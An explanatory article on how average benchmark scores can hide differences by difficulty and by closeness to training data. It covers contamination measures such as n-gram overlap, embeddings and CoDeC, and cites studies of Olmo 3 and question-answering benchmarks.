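# Splitting benchmark results by difficulty and by closeness to training data

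## What can an average benchmark score hide?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Each one is called a test case or item, and evaluators score it separately, usually with a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. Developers announce the aggregate score, which is the average of those marks over the whole set. Many of the systems tested are language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous collection of examples called the training set.

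An average score depends on the test cases as well as on the system. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Evaluators who tested the same program only on light-skinned faces would have reported a much higher accuracy.

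A stratum (plural strata) is a group of cases that share a stated property and that evaluators score separately. For example, skin type can define the strata for a face classifier. Difficulty and closeness to the training data matter a great deal for language models and for programs that predict molecular structures. Difficulty is how hard a case is by a stated measure, such as the time a person needs for it. Closeness is how similar a case is to the most similar training example, by a stated measure such as shared wording. A case is near if its closeness is high and far if its closeness is low.

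### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose every case falls in exactly one of k strata. Write wᵢ for the share of the cases that fall in stratum i, and pᵢ for the model's success rate there. The aggregate score S is then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, use this formula in a study of 19 benchmarks. It is an identity, so it holds for any model and any way of dividing the test set. The shares wᵢ add to 1 and together form the benchmark's mix. They count as much toward the score as the success rates do, although they describe the test, not how well the model does on any kind of case.

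In the identity, stratum i contributes wᵢpᵢ to the average score S, so its share of the model's successes is wᵢpᵢ / S. This share is larger than wᵢ, the stratum's share of the test, exactly when the model's success rate on the stratum, pᵢ, is larger than S.

A benchmark might have 100 cases, 70 close to the training data and 30 far from it. If model A solves 90% of the near cases and 10% of the far ones, and model B solves 66% of each, both average 66%.

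| | Near cases (70) | Far cases (30) | Aggregate score | Near cases' share of successes | Score on work that is 20% near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 95% | 26% |
| Model B | 66% | 66% | 66% | 70% | 66% |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard, but 63 of A's 66 successes are near cases. If only 20% of a user's work is near, A should succeed 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, while B should succeed 66% of the time whatever the mix. A's expected score rises by 0.8 points for each percentage point of near cases, so A is the better choice only when more than 70% of the work is near. These estimates assume that the two success rates carry over from the benchmark to the user's work, and anyone who reweights a score to a target workload has to defend that assumption.

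Two models with nearly the same average score can be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug was better at logical deduction. Models can also differ in this way within a single task. On 250 items about humorous misspellings of names, two variants of the Mistral 7B model got 109 and 113 right, but one led by about 30 points where the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 where it was C. Differences by subject are common too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of model pairs rank in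 the opposite order on science questions than on questions about art and sports.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues changed the mix directly by removing cases from over-represented topics in a benchmark. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, shifted substantially, while accuracy on the reading test BoolQ stayed comparatively stable. We would expect such a contrast from the identity, because changing the mix moves the score only if success rates differ between strata.

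Readers can't work out the success rates behind S without the result for each case. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should routinely release the result for each item, and its authors have built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items.

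### Memorisation, generalisation and contamination

Separating cases close to the training data from those far from it helps distinguish memorisation from generalisation. Memorisation is success that depends on the model having trained on that case or a near copy, while generalisation is success on cases with no near copy in the training data. Only generalisation gives much reason to expect success on material that nobody has written down yet.

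Contamination is the presence of test cases, or their equivalents, in the training data. *Test of Time* (2025) lists forms such as exact copies, near-duplicates and derivative content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, study semantic duplicates, which are training examples with the same content as a test case in different words or form. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it teaches a model enough to solve the test case. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) extends the term to benchmarks whose source material is in the training data, and to forecasting questions whose outcome was already known when the training data ended.

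Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten pre-2021 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, but none of a more recent set. Ten problems is a small sample, but if those rates held, an evaluator could have produced any average score from 0 to 100% by choosing what share of the problems were old.

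Memorisation and generalisation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Spiesberger and colleagues took Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and trained it further on duplicates of half the murder mysteries in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy on the other half, which they left out of this extra training, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because the model started near chance there. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improved on unseen cases, but perhaps only on those from the same benchmark.

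### A different mix for every model

Difficulty, at least when measured by human effort, depends only on the test case, while closeness to training data also depends on the model. Researchers used to fix the training and test sets together, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but now developers choose what their models train on and other people write the tests. The same question can therefore be close to one model's training data and far from another's. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines a model as clean or contaminated only relative to a given benchmark.

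In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, for example, Douven (2026) put 208 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market to 15 language models. For each model, Douven sorted the questions by whether the answer became known before or after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This is only a rough measure of closeness to training data, because the data may not include every outcome that was public before the cutoff. The answers to 27 questions were known before the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared with 156 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. So 129 questions counted as close to the training data for Sonnet but far from it for GPT-5.2.

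Outsiders usually cannot determine the mix for a given model. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in 2024 and found that the developers of only nine had published either the training data or adequate statistics on its overlap with public tests. *Benchmark Contamination* suggests that the truthful entry is often "unknown" for models whose developers keep the data private.

### How the better model can get the lower score

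When models differ in how many benchmark cases are close to their training data, the average can hide something odder than a misleading tie. Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 100 cases are close to model C's training data, but only 30 are close to model D's.

| | Near cases | Far cases | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 85% of 80 | 20% of 20 | 72% |
| Model D | 90% of 30 | 30% of 70 | 48% |

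D scores higher than C on both near and far cases, but its average is 24 points lower because of its different mix of cases. With C's mix, D would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, six points above C. With its own mix, D scores 30 points lower than that.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. It also occurred early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, although the share was higher in China within every age group.

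An order can reverse only under two conditions. First, C and D must face different mixes of strata. If they faced the same shares wᵢ, D's lead would be the sum of wᵢ × (D's rate − C's rate), which is positive because every term is positive. Second, C's success rate in its best stratum (85%) must be higher than D's in its worst (30%). In simulations that the encyclopedia cites, the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table was 3% or less. Benchmark results are not random tables, however, because a model's exposure to the test questions during training depends on when they were published.

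Douven's counts contain a reversal that Douven does not mention. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Sonnet on questions from before each model's cutoff (77.8% against 69.9%) and on questions from after it (51.4% against 44.2%), but lower over all 208 questions (54.8% against 63.5%). Sonnet's overall lead of almost nine points is therefore not evidence that it forecasts better. GPT-5.2's two leads don't show that it is the better forecaster either, because each is smaller than its own standard error, and the groups contain different questions for the two models, so one model's "before" group may have been easier.

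Researchers disagree about how often contamination changes the order of models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four well-known benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with paraphrases that a model could not have memorised word for word. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. They attribute this to most of the models having had similar exposure, which raises all scores together. In their simulations, the order changed appreciably only once contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 percentage points over others. A paraphrase test misses models that trained on the paraphrases, but a further check with newly written questions still gave a correlation of 0.972.

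Douven found a correlation of only 0.53 between the ranking on all 208 questions and the ranking on 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff. Some of the difference must be noise from a small and partly different set of questions. The rest fits Xiao and Cheng's account well, because the number of questions whose answers a model could have seen ranged from none to 156. If models are equally exposed, a leaderboard's scores may be too high while its order is sound, but unequal exposure puts the order in doubt too. The usual error is probably to exaggerate a real lead rather than reverse it, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed, as Xiao and Cheng note.

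### Why difficulty needs its own axis

A problem's difficulty and its closeness to the training data can vary separately. A famous olympiad problem with solutions all over the web is hard but close to the training data, while a simple riddle that somebody made up this morning is easy but far from it. Splitting success rates by difficulty shows how hard problems can get before a model starts to fail, while splitting them by closeness shows how much its results depend on having seen something similar before.

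The distinction has a counterpart in item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability p that model m solves item i follows

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θₘ + βᵢ

where θₘ is the model's ability and βᵢ the easiness of the item. Easiness carries the index i alone, so an item is equally easy for everyone of the same ability. Models A and B from the first table cannot both fit this equation with the same item values, since A finds near cases far easier than far ones and B finds them equally easy. Luo and colleagues add a term that depends on the model and the item jointly. Closeness to the training data would show up in such a term, but so would any other affinity between a model and a kind of question, such as the preference for certain answer options that they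 found.

Difficulty and closeness to training data are separate axes, but they can be correlated. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in Codeforces problems, where semantic duplicates were more common for problems with lower difficulty ratings. In such benchmarks, a high score on near cases is partly due to those cases being easy. The correlation can also run the other way. In ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies in Olmo 3's training data for at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, compared with about half of the benchmark overall. The developers have since corrected this. Bigger grids generally make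 harder puzzles, so a split by closeness alone would compare harder near cases with easier far ones, and could make the benefit of having seen the answers look smaller than it was.

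## How is a test case's closeness to the training data measured?

To measure how close a test case is to the training data, researchers compare it with every training example, score the similarity of each pair, and keep the highest score. They repeat this for every test case and then sort the cases into groups from near to far. If T is the training set and sim(x, t) is the similarity between test case x and training example t, the closeness of x is

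c(x) = the largest value of sim(x, t) over all t in T

A common choice for sim is cosine similarity. The researcher turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²))

The simplest vectors are word counts, which give a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions). *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) pairs the test question "where are the cones in the eye located" with the training question "where are cone cells located in the eye". The test question has "the" twice and six other words once, so its vector has length √(4 + 6) = √10. The training question has eight different words, so its vector has length √8. The shared words contribute 2 for "the" and 1 each for "where", "are",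 "in", "eye" and "located", for a total of 7. The similarity is 7 / (√10 × √8) = 0.78. Another training question, about when the 2018 Oscar nominations are announced, shares only "are" and "the" and gets 0.34. If these were the only two training examples, the test question's closeness would be 0.78.

However, word counts are a poor guide to meaning. The table adds a second paraphrase from Lewis and colleagues and a pair with reversed meaning from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words.

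| Pair | Same question? | Word-count similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "where are the cones in the eye located" / "where are cone cells located in the eye" | Yes | 0.78 |
| "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" / "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru" | Yes | 0.41 |
| "Can a bad person become good?" / "Can a good person become bad?" | No | 1.00 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the Inca pair also accepts the reversed one.

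Keeping only the best match causes errors too, because the most similar training example may not be the one that reveals the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of Codeforces problems. The top match was a duplicate for only 28% of problems, but 76% had at least one duplicate among the top hundred matches from each training dataset.

### Shared word sequences

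Developers of language models have mostly looked for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), but their rules vary widely. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPT-3 team flagged a test case if it shared a single n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each case. Google's PaLM team flagged a case only if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, and Meta's Llama 2 team allowed a few mismatched tokens within a run.

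Singh and colleagues compared four such measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. They judged each measure by how much higher a model scored on the whole benchmark than on the cases the measure didn't flag. The best measure overall used the length of the longest single match as a fraction of the test case. Adding up all the matches gives high contamination scores to cases made of stock phrases, such as "is to the left of the red ball", that come from unrelated documents. Measures missed contaminated cases when they required matches longer than 8 tokens or ignored matches that occurred only once in the training data. One weakness of judging measures by this score gap is that a measure also does well if the cases it flags are easy for some other reason.

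The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) handles stock phrases differently, giving more weight to n-grams that few documents contain. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows two different algebra questions that an n-gram check matches because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

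Missed matches are the bigger problem. Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, until an n-gram check no longer matched them to the originals. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the rephrased questions, and its accuracy on the originals rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. The model went through the questions 16 times, far more than it would with a stray web page, but the experiment shows that a test case can be very close to the training data without sharing long runs of words with it. None of the published filters and standard checks that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they found. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions, discussions of a problem and synthetic data can also remain in the training data after developers delete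 the exact question.

### Embeddings and human judgement

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so cosine similarity between embeddings can detect paraphrases that share few words. According to Yang and colleagues, it can miss translations unless the network was trained on several languages.

Measured closeness depends on which network produces the vectors. *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors* (Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi, 2023) compares general-purpose embeddings with embeddings from a network trained for the task. For the test question "who heads the executive department of west virginia government", the general embedding retrieved a training question about the head of the executive branch, while the task-specific embedding retrieved one about who began the Reformation in Zurich.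 The paper scores each test case by its average similarity to the five nearest training examples. Across eleven datasets, the mean score ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 with general embeddings and from 0.88 to 0.98 with task-specific ones, so a score of 0.8 would be high for the first kind and low for the second.

Measured closeness also rises with the number of training examples searched, because a larger set offers more chances of a good match. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, the mean similarity was 0.48 against 1,000 random training examples and 0.72 against the full training set. Searching only part of the training data can therefore underestimate closeness but never overestimate it. Full searches, however, require a lot of computing. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data, and that still took two days on eight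 high-end processors.

Two problems can have very similar embeddings without being equivalent. In the same search, between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using an embedding search to find candidate pairs and then a strong language model to judge each pair. Spiesberger and colleagues used this method and checked the judge against their own labels. The judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was broader and included the test problem.

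People can also judge closeness. Lewis and colleagues showed annotators up to 50 training questions with answers similar to the test question's, and asked whether any was a paraphrase with the same answer. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100. This is probably the most trustworthy measure, but it is slow, gives a yes or no instead of a degree, and depends on an automatic search to pick the candidates. Some pairs also have no clear answer. When the *PAWS* team asked five people whether "why is 20th-century music so different from 21st-century music" means the same with the centuries swapped, three said no and two said yes.

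### Answers, entities and facts

A test question can be new even when its answer appears in the training data. Lewis and colleagues therefore separate answer overlap, where some training question has the same answer, from question overlap, where a training question is also a paraphrase of the test question. Answer overlap is easy to compute and much more common, but it is weak evidence of closeness because thousands of unrelated questions have the answer "India" or "2011". It does matter for a model that can only choose among answers from its training data. A test question can also closely resemble a training question but have a different answer, as the West Virginia question and its nearest training question show.

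For factual questions, some researchers count how often the fact occurs in the training text instead of looking for the best match. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises the people, places and things named in a document. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These documents don't always state the fact. In a check of 300 questions with one document each, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Counting only one of the two names is a worse measure. For facts whose two names occurred together fewer than five times, the count for either name alone did not correlate with accuracy. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both names occur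 in the same sentence. This stricter count misses passages that name Dante in one sentence and give "his" birthplace in the next.

Counts are also unreliable when a person or thing has several names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. Accuracy was associated both with how often the name in the question occurred in the training data and with how often the subject occurred under any name. A count of one name therefore understates exposure, while a combined count hides that a model may answer correctly under only one name. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*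 (2026) uses a combined count over the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data.

Some fields need their own measures. For computer code, *CODECLEANER* (2024) divides the number of characters in matching 50-grams by the total number of characters, ignoring spaces. A snippet with 200 matching characters out of 488 has an overlap of 0.41. For programs that predict how a small molecule binds to a protein, researchers compare the shape of the binding pocket and the position of the molecule inside it.

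### How much do test sets overlap with their own training sets?

Many older benchmarks come with a training set, and Kambhatla and colleagues measured how close the test cases are to it. On eight classification tasks, they used a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the training example most similar to the test case and returns that example's answer. The table compares this baseline with random guessing and with RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained on each task.

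| Test set | Random guess | Copying the nearest label | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 26% | 90% | 95% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 45% | 81% | 95% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 49% | 79% | 97% |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | 56% | 63% | 92% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 33% | 46% | 90% |
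| ANLI (the same, written to fool models) | 34% | 35% | 57% |
| WinoGrande (commonsense puzzles) | 50% | 52% | 78% |

Copying closes 92% of the gap between guessing and the trained model on AG News, but only 8% on WinoGrande. Overlap was generally higher in datasets of text from ordinary users or publications than in those constructed by researchers or paid writers. Kambhatla and colleagues note that the naturally occurring datasets were also easier, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Copying can also succeed without near-duplicates when there are few labels, since reports of two different football matches both belong under "sports". Lewis and colleagues applied a stricter test, judging whether questions were paraphrases, and still found a match in the training set for roughly 30% of the questions in three question-answering benchmarks.

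Similarity to the training data helped the trained model mainly when the nearest training example had the right label for the test case. Kambhatla and colleagues split each test set by whether these labels matched, then compared the 30% of cases most similar to the training data with the 30% least similar. When the labels matched, accuracy was higher on the most similar cases in all eight datasets. When the labels differed, accuracy was lower on the most similar cases in five of the eight. On ANLI, it was 49% on the most similar cases and 60% on the least similar, perhaps because the model applied the training example's label to a test case that only looked alike. A similarity measure that compares only the questions mixes cases with matching and differing labels, so it can understate how much a similar example with the right label helps.

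These figures measure overlap with each benchmark's own training set. Current language models have trained on far more text, which their developers usually keep secret.

### When the training data are secret

The most common substitute for searching the training data is to compare a test case's release date with the model's training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks from biomedical studies, tests eight models with stated cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, and uses only papers that became public after June 2026. It dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates that had come out earlier as preprints. It also advises against the easier method of telling a model to ignore what it learned after some date, because models still use the later knowledge.

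A test case dated after a model's training cutoff isn't necessarily far from its training data. One reason is that the stated cutoff may not cover all of the training. Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text, then refine it in a shorter stage called post-training, and the cutoff usually refers only to pretraining. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) discusses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025 but was released in February 2026. The physics olympiad took place in July 2025, so its problems could have been in the post-training data. To rule this out, a test case must have appeared after the model's release.

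A test case published after the model's release can still be close to the training data, because its content may be old. An examiner can reuse a familiar idea with new numbers, and a new problem can have a semantic duplicate in a ten-year-old textbook. The date rules out training on that publication, but closeness depends on the most similar training example, whatever its age.

Comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff does not settle how close those cases are to the training data. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. All three models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for some other competitions were mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varies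 from year to year. *Test of Time* found no drop after the cutoff for eight models on questions drawn from 26 months of research papers.

Another approach is to measure closeness in a public training set and assume that the secret one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages. They also ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections, and the rankings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This gives some support to the assumption for well-known facts, but less for test questions, which may be in one developer's data and not in another's. Spiesberger and colleagues, who used Olmo 3 as a stand-in, expect the leading companies' training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, because those sets are larger and include more deliberately rephrased text.

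### Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Outsiders who can't search the training data can look for traces of it in the model's responses. One simple test gives the model the first half of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may complete a predictable text that wasn't in its training data, and may fail to complete a text if the training data contained only a paraphrase of it. Other tests measure the probability a model assigns to a text, but models assign high probability to easy text whether or not they were trained on it.

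Contamination detection via context (CoDeC), a method from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, uses the change in that probability instead of its level. It has four steps:

1. Take a text x from the dataset and record the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen text from the same dataset in front of x, and record the average for x again.
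3. Subtract the first value from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for the other texts. The CoDeC score is the percentage for which Δ(x) is negative.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model predict the text that follows, because it shows the style and format. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and tends to disrupt the memorised sequence, so the model assigns the text a lower probability.

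Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. A dataset that a model trained on scored higher than one it didn't train on 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. They then examined more than 40 recent models, most of which scored below 80% on popular benchmarks. One Qwen 2.5 model had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 27% on the test questions. This fits the developers' account that they trained on the training questions and filtered out overlaps with the test questions.

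The method makes errors in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat had made it bad at continuing ordinary text. Datasets that a model has not trained on can reach 60% if they resemble its training data or if their texts have little in common. One of the highest-scoring was a book that Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, added after April 2025. The models had trained on other books from the same library, so its style was fairly close to their training data. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored only 45% on the GSM8K training questions in the full results of Zawalski and colleagues, although its developers had included those questions in its training data. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a large model never trained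 on a benchmark.

CoDeC has two further drawbacks for splitting a test set. It needs the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which many commercial services don't provide. It also produces one score for a whole dataset. About 100 texts are enough for a stable score, so an evaluator could score each stratum separately, but this may not separate near cases from far ones. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions they had left out.

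## Do language models do better on questions that resemble their training data?

Some older benchmarks make this easy to check, because the systems under test learned from a training set that came with the benchmark. Lewis and colleagues used three such benchmarks of factual questions in 2020. They sorted the test questions into three strata:

- Repeated question: some training question is a paraphrase of the test question and has the same answer.
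- Seen answer only: no training question is a paraphrase, but at least one has the same answer.
- Neither: the answer never occurs in the training set.

Three expert annotators took 1,000 random questions from each test set and looked for paraphrases of them in the training data. In Natural Questions, the set of Google queries, 32.5% of the questions had one. The team examined 100 repeated questions and found that 81 differed from a training question by only a word or two. For example, both questions in one pair asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one named the band Pink Floyd and the other called *The Wall* a movie. None of the three benchmarks had exact duplicates, so a search for identical questions would have found no overlap.

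The table shows how four systems performed on Natural Questions. BART and T5 are language models that had to answer from memory. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each question and composed an answer from them. The nearest-neighbour baseline copied the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | Repeated question | Seen answer only | Neither | Whole test | Repeated questions' share of successes |
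|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 51.4% | 46% |
| T5 | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% | 36.6% | 71% |
| BART | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 26.5% | 86% |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 91% |

The last column follows from the identity for the average score. A repeated question always has a seen answer too. Since 63.6% of the questions had a seen answer, the middle stratum makes up 63.6 − 32.5 = 31.1% of the test, which leaves 36.4% with neither. BART's successes, as a percentage of all questions, are then

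0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43

and repeated questions supply 21.97 / 25.43 = 86% of them. (The total is a little below the reported 26.5% because the annotators labelled only a sample.) The baseline matched BART's total score, although it can only repeat answers from the training set.

FiD scored 25 points higher than BART overall, but only about one of those points came from repeated questions, which made up nearly a third of the test. T5 beat FiD by six points on repeated questions but trailed it by 25 on questions with neither a paraphrase nor their answer in the training data.

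Training may not explain the whole gap between strata. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are rarer in the "neither" stratum, so its questions may be harder for any system. Even though FiD could look up the answers to new questions, it scored 37 points lower on them than on repeated ones.

### Duplicates in the training data of a recent model

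Spiesberger and colleagues could check a more recent model, Olmo 3, because its training data are public. Their figures differ between versions of the paper, and those given here are from the latest unless stated otherwise.

For each test item, they took 100 texts from each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. For the two programming benchmarks, they used one language model to check whether each text supplied the algorithm that the test problem needs, and a stronger one to recheck the positives. The results varied a lot by benchmark.

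| Benchmark | Items with a duplicate in the data searched |
|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 100%, semantic |
| Codeforces (competition programming) | 76%, semantic |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | at least 49.5%, exact |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | none found |

MBPP and MuSR therefore can't be split by closeness, because every MBPP item is close to the training data and no MuSR item is. The 76% for Codeforces is a minimum, because the search was partial and the judge missed some duplicates.

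Finding duplicates in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the score. ZebraLogic allows a rough estimate, because the exact copies, which covered half the benchmark, were in the data for only the last of Olmo 3's three post-training stages. The model scored 18% after the first stage, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last rise mostly to the copies. If they are right, the copies added at most 4.5 points, less than the 10.4 points the model gained in the second stage without them.

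### What happened when researchers added duplicates on purpose

For a cleaner test, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further) on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves, as in the MuSR experiment described earlier. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote worked solutions for the duplicates. The detailed accuracies below come from an earlier version of the paper, and the gains match the rounded gains in the latest version.

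| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy before | Duplicated half | Other half | Gap between halves | Gain on duplicated half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 | 21.9 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | −0.4 | 21.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 | 8.7 |

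The last two columns matter for anyone who splits a benchmark by closeness, because duplicates can raise accuracy on far cases as well as near ones. If duplicates add a points on near cases and b points on far ones, and the two groups would otherwise have scored the same, the split shows a gap of a − b, which understates the benefit to near cases by b. On MuSR, b was almost as large as a. An evaluator who had only the fine-tuned model would see 87.9% on near cases and 87.3% on far ones, and would probably conclude that contamination made no difference, even though it had raised the overall score by more than 21 points.

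For exact copies of MBPP, b was only 2.4, and the split would have shown most of the effect. It's hard to predict which benchmarks will behave like MuSR and which like MBPP. The ZebraLogic row is also hard to interpret, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of those puzzles, so neither half of the split was really new to it. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic hardly helped on either half, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to 28%.

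In an earlier version of the paper, the team reports that the original model scored about six points higher on the second half of MBPP than on the first. This difference could account for part of the 7-point gain from semantic duplicates on the second half. The same duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming than shallow generalisation.

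Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to the test items. This barely changed accuracy on MuSR or MBPP, so they conclude that duplication matters but similarity alone does not. The comparison is persuasive for MBPP, since the training data contained plenty of other programming exercises. It is weaker for MuSR, because the training data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, and even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. The model may have benefited simply from practice at this type of puzzle. Fine-tuning it on new mysteries with different solutions would help test this.

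These experiments used far more duplication than ordinary training, so the team also tested a more realistic rate. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 of all training texts. The team mixed MuSR duplicates into general training examples at that rate. Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR items without duplicates than they did after training on clean examples. An earlier version of the paper called the evidence for this effect mixed.

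Four duplicates is a realistic number for one item, but the total may not be realistic for a benchmark. The duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the 10,000 training examples. The duplication rate also comes from simple programming exercises, which are common on the web, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

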